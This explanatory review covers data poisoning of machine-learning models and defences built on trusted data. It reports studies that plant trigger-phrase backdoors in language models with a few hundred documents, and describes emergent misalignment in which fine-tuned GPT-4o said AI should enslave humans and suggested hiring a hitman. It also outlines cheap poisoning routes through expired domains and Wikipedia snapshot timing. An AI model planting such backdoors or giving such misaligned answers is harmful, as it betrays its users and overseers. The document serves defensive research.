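A poisoned model was supposed to produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger, a short fixed phrase, and to write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 new prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated.

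The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 or 500 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The timing supports the same conclusion. According to the charts in Anthropic's account of the study, the backdoor appeared about a quarter of the way through training with 500 poisoned documents, and between about 45% and 75% of the way through with 250, depending on the model. In both cases, the models had seen roughly 100 to 190 poisoned documents by then. However, the strength of the effect differed between model sizes. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by about 240 for the smallest model and by 400 or more for the others by the end of training.

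In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate. The models kept writing English when the trigger was absent, even when the prompt contained a similar-looking phrase.

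The attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same training batch. The weights change only once per batch, so the model may need a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. The researchers doubt that real attackers could concentrate their poison in this way.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard language tests as a model fine-tuned without poison. Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

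The invoice example suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters more here than their share of the data. Genuine invoices contradict the false ones, so an attacker facing ten times as much genuine mail needs ten times as many false invoices. But a rare trigger almost never appears in genuine text, so extra clean documents contain almost nothing that contradicts the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution. If the first explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should stay constant for backdoors with rare triggers, but not for poison that conflicts with clean data.

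Further training on clean data can still weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia experiment, at least 1,700 further training steps without poison gradually lowered the attack success rate. How quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and did not identify a general rule.

The study leaves practical questions open. Its largest model was small by current standards. The pretraining attacks made models produce gibberish or switch languages. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or insert flaws into code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

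The study also doesn't show how easily an attacker could get documents into a real training set. Anthropic argues that this access is the attacker's main difficulty, rather than the number of documents. Wikipedia is one possible route. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset.

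Some people already poison public data openly. In 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn wrong associations. The artists aim to discourage companies from using their work without permission.

### False medical information

Poison can also be ordinary misinformation with no trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding false medical claims to the training data of language models. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation making up 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers by 4.8% on prompts meant to draw them out. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

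The effect was small, but anyone who asks about the affected subject could encounter it without knowing a secret phrase. Benchmarks can miss it because they cover many subjects and may barely test the false claims. The team also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Checking answers against trusted knowledge in this way can work even if nobody finds the poison in the training data.

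This result does not show whether the effect depends on the number of false documents or on their share of the training data. Accurate medical text contradicts the misinformation, so the share may well matter more than it did for the gibberish backdoor.

### When narrow bad examples cause broad harm

In the attacks described so far, the model learned roughly the behaviour in the poisoned data. Fine-tuning a language model on bad examples from a narrow domain can also make it behave badly in ways the examples never showed, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

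Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests.

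The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o judged how harmful the answers were. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

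The model had learned its narrow task and applied it to new examples of the same kind, so the usual test, on held-out fine-tuning data, would have shown good generalisation. The model failed only on other kinds of input. Stopping training when the error on the held-out data started to rise would therefore not have prevented the failure.

Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Models that the researchers fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code alone is not enough to cause it. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. When the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching, the broad misalignment did not appear either.

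The code was the same in the third comparison, so its flaws can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the answers imply. Giving flawed code to someone who asked for it is helpful, but giving it without warning to someone who didn't is harmful, and the model may learn to be helpful or harmful more generally.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a trait inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature was most active on text by morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined.

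The researchers then found that directly strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. This is stronger evidence that the feature causes misalignment than the correlation alone. They propose that models learn many kinds of character during pretraining, and that making a malicious character more prominent helps the model produce the bad training answers but also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour.

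The same work found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and it is also harder for a defender to spot when checking data by hand. The effect also appeared in versions of GPT-4o without safety training, so it does not depend on fine-tuning undoing that training.

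The format of a question also affects how often a poisoned model misbehaves. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model they had instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model misbehaved most when questions had the same format as the training data. The models trained on insecure code likewise gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of code.

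An attacker could combine this effect with a backdoor. Betley and colleagues trained models that behaved badly only when a particular word appeared in the user's message.

### How much bad data causes emergent misalignment

In those first experiments, all of the fine-tuning data was bad. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 examples to find out how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure. With 5% bad data, the "toxic persona" feature was already noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. The researchers warn that smaller percentages are not necessarily safe, since earlier attacks have worked with much less bad data.

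Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct. Their charts show noticeable misalignment in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and none for code. This evidence is weaker because they describe the effects of 10% to 25% bad data as insignificant in one place but report a tenfold increase in harmful answers in another.

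The two sets of results differ by a factor of about three for health advice, so a defender should not treat either number as a threshold. Both experiments also kept the dataset size fixed, so we can't tell whether the share of bad examples matters or their number. A quarter of 6,000 is 1,500 examples, six times the number of documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. Correct health advice directly contradicts incorrect advice, so good examples may weaken the effect of bad ones here, which they can't do when a trigger is rare.

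Both experiments also treat all bad examples in a set as interchangeable. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines which individual examples cause emergent misalignment. If a few examples cause most of the misalignment, two datasets with the same share of bad data could produce very different models.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a low misalignment score on general questions can be misleading. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were normal. The fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. At all three levels, the models gave no misaligned answers to general questions. They did give misaligned answers to questions involving fish or the sea, and did so more often as the share of poisoned recipes rose.

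The good recipes contained no fish, so the training data had no examples of good behaviour in that context. The models learned to behave well in general but badly when fish came up. The subject acted much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted a secret phrase. Adding good examples may therefore hide the problem from a general test unless the good examples cover the same subjects as the bad ones.

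## Collecting and checking a trusted set

Trusted examples take time to collect or check, so trusted sets are usually small. A defender should ask whether the rest of the data is worth using at all before deciding how to combine it with the trusted set.

### Whether to use the untrusted data

The question is easiest to answer for estimating an average. Suppose a quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and the defender has 100 trusted measurements of it. Their average will typically be off by about 1/√100 = 0.10. The defender also has 10,000 untrusted measurements. If these were all genuine, their average would be off by about 0.01, but an attacker has shifted some of them by 3.

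If the attacker has shifted 5% of the untrusted examples, the average moves by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and the defender does better with the trusted set alone. If the attacker has shifted only 1%, the average moves by 0.03, and the untrusted data's error, including the effect of the poison, is about a third of the trusted set's.

The two sources are equally accurate at a poisoning rate of about 3.3%. More untrusted data would hardly change this, because it reduces the random error but not the shift. Matching the accuracy of the 10,000 untrusted measurements takes about 45 trusted ones at 5% poison and about 1,000 at 1%.

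Medical statisticians face the same choice when they have a small randomised trial and a large set of patient records that may be biased. In *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) proved that an either/or rule comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The rule uses the trial alone if the bias is large compared with the trial's random error, and otherwise pools the two sources as if there were no bias.

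*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) examines how much that constant factor matters in samples of limited size. In the example with 5% poison, giving the untrusted average 31% of the weight would reduce the error from 0.10 to about 0.083, but the defender would need to know the size of the bias to choose that weight.

Pooling can also work with many biased sources if their biases cancel out on average, according to *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026). Honest mistakes by unrelated suppliers might cancel like this, but an attacker's contributions are all biased in the same direction.

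Defenders rarely know the bias. Chen and colleagues give a method that works without knowledge of the bias and nearly matches the either/or rule, but they prove that confidence intervals can't adapt in the same way. Unless there is a strong reason to believe the bias is small, an interval that is valid whatever the bias can't be much narrower than one based on the trial alone. Untrusted data can therefore improve an estimate without giving the defender a much tighter guarantee on its error.

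In the example, the trusted and untrusted averages differ by about 0.15 with 5% poison. Chance alone produces a difference at least that large about one time in seven, so the defender can't tell whether there is any poison.

Training a classifier takes much more data than estimating one number. A hundred examples are far too few to train an image network from scratch, so using the trusted set alone is more realistic for simple models. The calculation also covers only average error, which a backdoor may hardly change, so a defender worried about backdoors might reject data even if it would improve average accuracy.

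To apply the rule, the defender needs an estimate of the poisoning rate. If checkers examine 100 random untrusted examples and find no poison, the rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. That limit is just under the break-even point in the example, but it holds only if the checkers can recognise poison.

### What inspectors miss

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested this with 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack. A separate group of three inspectors examined each set and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

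| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed | Poison left among approved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Label and image | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

The last column follows from the miss rates and the 9.13% of clean images that the inspectors wrongly rejected. Someone who rejected a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poison, so the inspectors did little better than chance on poisoned images with correct labels. Inspection reduced the share of these images only from 10% to about 9.5%.

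CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with larger ones. The results still suggest that people can't rule out clean-label poison by looking at an image quickly.

Inspection produces a cleaner trusted set when the original data is cleaner. If only 1% of the images had been poisoned, by attacks that change both label and image, about one in 800 of the images the same inspectors approved would have been poisoned.

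### How clean the trusted set must be

Even a little leftover poison can ruin a defence. Zeng and colleagues took five defences that rely on a trusted set and added poisoned or mislabelled examples to that set:

| Defence and measure | Bad examples in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad examples | No defence, or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
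| MNTD: AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success rate after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU: attack success rate after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training on mislabelled data | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

*META-SIFT* says in its abstract that less than 1% of poison in the trusted set causes the damage, but among these tests that is true only of I-BAU. Contamination across the tests ranged from 0.8% to 20%, and MW-Net kept more than half of its benefit when 20% of its trusted labels were wrong. Random labelling mistakes are probably less dangerous here than backdoor examples.

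Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both repair a backdoored model by adding a reconstructed trigger to some trusted images and training the model to give those images their proper labels. Poisoned images in the trusted set counteract this by training the model to give images with the trigger the attacker's label. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, and Zeng and colleagues think this is why a few poisoned images can outweigh them.

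Larger trusted sets are harder to keep clean. If 0.1% of a data source is poisoned, 100 random examples have a 90% chance of containing no poison, but 1,000 have only a 37% chance. A defender who enlarges the trusted set by checking each example less carefully may end up with a weaker defence.

### Records of where data came from

Because inspection misses so much, it matters who could have altered an example before the defender received it. The safest examples are usually those the defender collected. A company building a spam filter could ask its staff to label mail they have received, and it would then know who had handled each label. An outsider could still send a poisoned email, but could not choose its label.

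The main official advice on data from elsewhere is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends recording where each piece of data came from and every change to it in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data.

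These records are also useful after an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to attacks and defences, describes "poison forensics", which traces a failure in a finished model back to the training examples that caused it. If the defender knows who supplied those examples, they can then check everything else from the same supplier.

The agencies' sheet describes two cheap attacks on web data. One targets large datasets that are lists of web addresses, where each user downloads the files separately. When a site's owner lets the domain expire, an attacker can buy it and replace the files. Buying enough domains to poison such a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M.

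A cryptographic hash defends against this. It is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset's publisher lists the hash of each file, and users discard any download whose hash doesn't match. Vassilev and colleagues recommend the same check.

The other attack exploits Wikipedia's snapshots, the downloadable copies of the site that it publishes twice a month. An attacker who knows when a page will be copied can edit it just beforehand, so that the snapshot includes the edit before volunteers remove it. Hashes don't help, because the publisher would compute them from the poisoned page. The sheet instead advises Wikipedia to copy pages in random order, or to hold back edits until someone has reviewed them.

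Any hash or signature has the same weakness. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns, in guidance issued with the NSA and other agencies, that these checks don't cover changes made before publication. They show that a file matches what its source published, but not that its examples are correct, which the trusted set requires. A supplier's certificate has a similar gap if, as the guidance suggests, it rules out only data already known to be compromised.

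Pages crawled straight from the web may have no publisher to supply hashes. The NSA and its partners suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. They recommend that organisations without the resources to check crawled data avoid it for now.

They suggest countering false information by adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This may work against false claims, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest it won't stop a backdoor with a rare trigger.

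### Finding clean examples in untrusted data

Some defenders have no reliable source and must find their trusted set within the untrusted data. This is easier than removing all the poison, because they can discard any doubtful example as long as a few hundred clean ones remain.

Ordinary outlier detection isn't reliable enough to select a trusted set. Zeng and colleagues used five automated methods to pick the 100 most normal-looking images from each CIFAR-10 class. Across four attacks, no method's selection from the attacked class was more than 94% clean, and some methods did worse than random selection. One method compared each image with a typical class member reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data. When the data contained a clean-label backdoor called Narcissus, all 100 images this method picked from the attacked class were poisoned, presumably because the model had learned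 the trigger as the most typical feature of the class.

Another method treated examples with a low loss early in training as poisoned. This is often true of backdoors, because a trigger is easy to learn, but networks usually fit random wrong labels late. When Zeng and colleagues tested the method on random label flips, it picked about 4.5 times as many bad examples as a random choice would. A defender who doesn't know the type of attack therefore can't tell whether a low early loss suggests that an example is clean.

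Their own algorithm, Meta-Sift, makes a broader assumption, that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. It looks for the way of splitting the dataset that makes a model trained on one part do as badly as possible on the other. Give each example *z*ᵢ a number *v*ᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 puts it fully in the training part. This gives another bilevel problem:

$$\max_{v}\;\sum_i (1-v_i)\,L\big(w^{*}(v),z_i\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^{*}(v)=\arg\min_{w}\sum_i v_i\,L(w,z_i)$$

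You can't tell from a good split which part is clean, because a model trained only on poisoned data would also do badly on clean data. Zeng and colleagues assume that less than half of each class is poisoned, so the larger part should be clean.

Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift approximates the search:

1. Train a classifier on all the data for one pass, with every example counting equally.
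2. Add a small second network that takes an example's loss and returns its weight *v*ᵢ.
3. Go through the data once more in small batches. For each batch, make a trial update to the classifier using the current weights. Then adjust the second network so that the examples it gives low weights are the ones on which the updated classifier does badly, and update the classifier properly with the new weights.
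4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with different random seeds to get several pairs of networks. The main experiments used five.
5. Make a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of the dataset for each pair. Have each pair weight the examples in its own copy, then average the weights for each example.
6. Keep the examples with the highest average weight in each class.

Stopping after one weighted pass leaves most weights high, which helps keep most of the data in the training part. The random alterations help because a clean image usually keeps a high weight when cropped or blurred, while a poisoned one may not.

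Zeng and colleagues tested up to 12 attacks on each of four image datasets. In every test in their main comparison, the 1,000 images Meta-Sift chose contained no poison. The same was true on CIFAR-10 when they raised the poisoning rate to about 40%. The chosen images also helped other defences. When I-BAU used them as its trusted set, it cut the success rate of the BadNets attack to 10.65%, compared with 12.58% when it used a truly clean set. The rate was 96.55% when the researchers picked the trusted set at random from the poisoned data.

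The method fails when clean examples aren't the majority. When half of the examples were poisoned, 12% to 32% of those it selected from the attacked classes were poisoned, depending on the attack. Zeng and colleagues also estimate that it can confidently pick out about 5% of a dataset, which they say is too little to train a good model directly.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to fool the method by adding noise that made the poisoned images look clean, but the 1,000 images it selected still included no poisoned ones. The BadNets result is good evidence for the method, because the disguised attack still worked about 90% of the time. The Narcissus result is much weaker evidence, because the noise cut that attack's success rate from 100% to below 10%. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could get past the method.

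Later methods use similar ideas. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) starts from a few highly typical examples and gradually adds more, and also assumes that poison is the minority in each class. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) looks for a small subset that covers the information in the clean data, without trying to keep every clean example.

Meta-Sift may favour typical examples and discard rare but correct ones along with the poison. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the examples it selects are unusually consistent, since each has kept a high weight under random alterations. A sifted set can still guide a defence, but the final test should use examples from another source.

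### How many examples, and which ones

The defences in the contamination tests used 100 or 1,000 trusted examples. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that defences that need clean data typically use a clean set about 5% the size of the training data, which would be 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Some methods assume as much as 20%.

How large a trusted set needs to be depends on its use. Choosing one setting takes fewer examples than training a model, and finding rare problems takes more than estimating average accuracy.

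Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that how trusted examples are spread across classes can matter more than how many there are. If a task has 100 equally common classes, a random trusted set of 100 examples will miss about 37 of them. Choosing one example from each class also takes 100 examples but covers every class. To estimate overall accuracy from such a set, the defender should weight each class by how common it is in real use.

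A trusted set needs hard cases as well as examples of every class. Suppose two people label each email and the company keeps only those they agree on. Newsletters that some people want and others consider spam will mostly disappear from the trusted set, and a defence that relies on the set may treat such newsletters as suspicious. The company could instead keep the emails they disagree on and have a third person decide the labels. The NSA and its partners also advise removing near-duplicates and keeping the training and test examples separate.

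### How a trusted set fails

A trusted set can fail in ways that don't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Contamination is the hardest failure to notice, because the defender uses the same set to judge everything else. According to the Australian guidance, any comparison with poisoned reference data is invalid.

One check is to split the trusted set into halves and run the same defence with each. If a single poisoned image is enough to break the defence, the defence should fail with the half that contains the image and work with the other. This doesn't help if both halves contain poison, so a second trusted set from an unrelated source is a better check.

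A class missing from the trusted set has a more visible effect. Han and colleagues point out that a defence with only clean examples to compare against must treat anything different from them as suspicious. If the spam company's trusted set has no email in Polish, its filter may reject most of the Polish mail in the training data. The defender can detect this problem by comparing rejection rates across classes, languages and suppliers, then checking some of the rejected examples by hand. If most of them are clean, the trusted set probably has a gap.

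Trusted data can also go out of date. The model may score as well as ever on last year's trusted emails while users report more mistakes on new ones. To measure this, the defender can verify a small sample of recent emails and compare the error rates on the old and new sets.

The NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes in performance probably come from natural drift in the data, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. This is only a rough guide, because an attacker can add poison slowly.

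Updating a model to keep up with drift can give an attacker a chance to poison the new data. Vassilev and colleagues describe factories where engineers often retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings, because normal readings change over time. An attacker can imitate faulty sensors while this data is being collected, so that the retrained detector accepts a later attack as normal. New trusted examples therefore need the same checks as the original ones, even when the model needs updating urgently.

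## Removing suspect examples by comparing them with trusted ones

The most direct way to combine a trusted set with untrusted data is to use the trusted set to filter the untrusted data. Some filters measure how an example affects the model's performance on trusted data, while others measure how closely the example resembles trusted data. The difference matters most for targeted attacks, because they can leave performance on the trusted set unchanged.

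### Retraining with and without each example

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, introduced Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, in 2008. They wanted to protect SpamBayes from spam stuffed with ordinary words. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training emails could use such spam to make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. RONI tests one candidate email at a time:

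1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from a pool of earlier mail.
2. Train SpamBayes twice, once on the 20 emails and once on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more validation emails it gets wrong when the candidate is in the training data.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the results.
5. Reject the candidate if the average harm is above a threshold.

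The training sets are tiny because one bad email has a visible effect among 20, but its effect among 10,000 would be too small to measure. RONI also treats the pool's labels as correct, so the pool has to be clean.

In the first test, adding a word-stuffed email to the training data made SpamBayes correctly identify, on average, at least 6.8 fewer of about 25 legitimate validation emails. Adding an ordinary spam email reduced that number by at most 4.4. A threshold between those two figures caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam, although the test covered only 120 ordinary spam emails and 15 repetitions of each of seven attacks.

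RONI failed against a targeted attack. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who sends a customer spam containing rivals' names and products, to stop the customer from receiving the rivals' bids. RONI couldn't distinguish these emails from ordinary spam, because their main effect is on a future email that is unlikely to resemble anything in the validation set. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a variant that measures each example's effect on a single input the model has already got wrong. This can help a defender investigate an attack, but only after it has succeeded at least once.

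Testing examples one at a time also misses poison that does harm only in combination, and attackers can exploit this. For example, three wrong labels reverse a vote among five neighbours, but any one of them alone leaves four correct votes, so each looks harmless when tested individually.

The number of training runs RONI needs grows with the number of candidates. Testing 10,000 emails with five extra runs each takes 50,000 runs. SpamBayes trains by counting words, so each run is quick, but with a neural network that takes an hour to train, the runs would take almost six years on one machine. RONI is now mainly of historical interest, though later filters try to estimate each example's effect on the trained model with less computation.

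### Estimating the effect without retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from the statistics of the early 1980s. The defender trains the model once, then estimates how the loss on a trusted example *t* would change if the training data did not include example *z*:

$$\text{change in loss on } t \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

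Here *n* is the number of training examples, and ∇*L* is an example's gradient at the trained weights. *H*, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Removing *z* can move the weights a long way in directions where this loss is nearly flat, but has little effect where it rises steeply, because there the other examples keep the weights close to their trained values. If the result is negative, the model would do better on *t* without *z*, so *z* is suspect.

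The approximation is close in a simple case. Suppose a model has a single weight, which learns the average of 100 measurements, and its loss on each is half the squared error, so *H* is 1. The average is 10, and one measurement is 40. Without ∇*L*(*t*), the formula gives the change in the weight itself. It predicts that removing this measurement lowers the average by (40 − 10)/100 = 0.30, and the actual decrease is 0.303.

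The approximation is worse for groups. If 90 measurements have a value of 10 and ten have a value of 40, the average is 13. Adding up the separate estimates for the ten high measurements predicts a fall of 2.7, but removing them all lowers the average by 3. If 40 of the 100 measurements are high, the estimates add up to 7.2 and the true fall is 12. Influence estimates therefore understate the effect of poison most when there is a lot of it.

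For a large network, *H* is too large to compute directly, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. Koh and Liang estimate the product of *H*⁻¹ and the trusted gradient from randomly sampled training examples. Scoring each training example then takes only its own gradient and one multiplication. On 55,000 MNIST images, about 50,000 samples were enough to predict closely how retraining would change a simple linear classifier. A defender can average the gradients over the whole trusted set first, and then has to estimate the product only once for the entire filter.

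The total computation is then closer to a few extra passes through the data than to thousands of training runs, and researchers still use influence estimates. For example, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) uses 1,000 clean documents to score the training data of text-summarising models. For a model with 400 million weights, the scoring takes under an hour on one graphics processor.

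The theory assumes that training has reached a single best solution, which is rarely true of neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that the estimates may not match the results of retraining, but that they still found mislabelled MNIST digits faster than random checking. That test scored each example by its effect on its own loss, so it needed no trusted data. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) reports that a rescaled estimate is better at picking out poisoned examples that work as a group.

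None of this fixes RONI's inability to detect some poison. If the trusted set contains nothing like the attacker's target, the poison may have almost no influence on the trusted loss.

### Finding the smallest set of label changes

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, dealt with groups of wrong labels by considering all the labels at once. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of label changes after which a newly trained model would agree with the trusted examples. If *Y* stands for the original labels and *Y*′ for the changed ones, DUTI minimises

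$$L_{\text{trusted}}\big(w^{*}(Y')\big) + L_{\text{train}}\big(w^{*}(Y'),Y'\big) + \gamma\, d(Y',Y)$$

where *w*\*(*Y*′) are the weights that result from training on the changed labels. The first term makes the model agree with the trusted examples. The second makes the changed labels consistent with one another, and the third charges a price γ for each change. This is another bilevel problem.

DUTI starts with a penalty for changing labels that is just low enough for some labels to change, and flags the examples whose labels changed. It then halves the penalty and searches again from the previous solution, until it has flagged as many examples as an expert has time to check. The examples it flags earliest are the most suspicious. To avoid trying every combination of labels, DUTI lets a label be fractional during the search, such as 70% "spam" and 30% "legitimate".

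In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared DUTI with influence estimates on 100 points drawn from a wave. They turned one of the wave's peaks upside down, which corrupted 24 points, and used only three trusted points, all near one side of that peak. Influence estimates flagged points near the trusted ones and missed half of the corrupted points, while DUTI flagged points across the whole peak. Correcting only the labels near the trusted points would leave those labels inconsistent with their neighbours, so DUTI's second term spreads the correction further.

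DUTI also ranked wrong labels better than influence estimates did on two real datasets. One had 340 loan applications for training, 96 of them wrongly labelled, and 40 trusted applications. The other had 1,000 people's income records, 218 of them wrongly labelled. A label counted as wrong if it disagreed with a model trained on other people's records, which came from applicants over 25 for the loans and from men for the incomes. The experiments therefore show that DUTI can find labels that depart from a chosen standard, which may itself be unfair.

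In a third test, a classifier had labelled 400 handwritten digits from blurred copies and got 133 wrong. With 160 trusted digits, DUTI found the correct label for more than half of these errors within its first 200 suggestions.

DUTI sometimes flags examples whose labels are correct. The model can disagree with a trusted example even when no label is wrong, because it is too simple to fit the true pattern, has little training data near that example, or is overfitting noise. DUTI then changes correct labels to remove the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore have an expert check each flagged example. If most of the flagged labels turn out to be right, the problem is probably the model or the coverage of the data.

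DUTI is no longer a practical filter. It has to retrain the model at every step of its search, which can take minutes per step on large datasets. The 2018 version handled only a few thousand training examples, and it requires a model with a single best solution, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

### Learning what clean data looks like

Filtering can also be based on an example's appearance instead of its effect. Without trusted data, the standard for what looks normal has to come from the poisoned dataset. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, compare each image with the average of every class, at several layers of an existing network, and remove the image if its closest class differs from its label. Those averages include the poisoned images, so the method depends on poison being too rare to shift the averages much. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018),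 in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poison that passed several similar filters and raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, take the standard from trusted data instead. A few trusted examples are not enough to train a good model of clean data, so De-Pois first makes more of them. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes artificial examples, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The method has three steps:

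1. Train a GAN on the trusted examples to make new examples of each class. An extra classifier checks whether each new example fits its intended label.
2. Combine trusted and artificial examples into a set as large as the original training data, and train a second GAN on it. Keep the discriminator, which gives higher scores to examples that resemble clean data.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the combined set. Reject any untrusted example that scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean.

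On CIFAR-10 the mean was −0.573 and the standard deviation 0.211, so the cut-off was −0.986. If clean scores are normally distributed, about 2.5% of clean images fall below this cut-off, so the filter would discard about 1,250 images from an unpoisoned training set of 50,000.

De-Pois needs a large trusted set. Chen and colleagues used 20% of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. When they reduced this share from 5% to 0.5%, the filter's accuracy and F1 fell from about 0.9 to 0.7. Accuracy is the share of examples that the filter correctly classifies as clean or poisoned. F1 combines precision (the share of examples put in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of that class that the filter finds).

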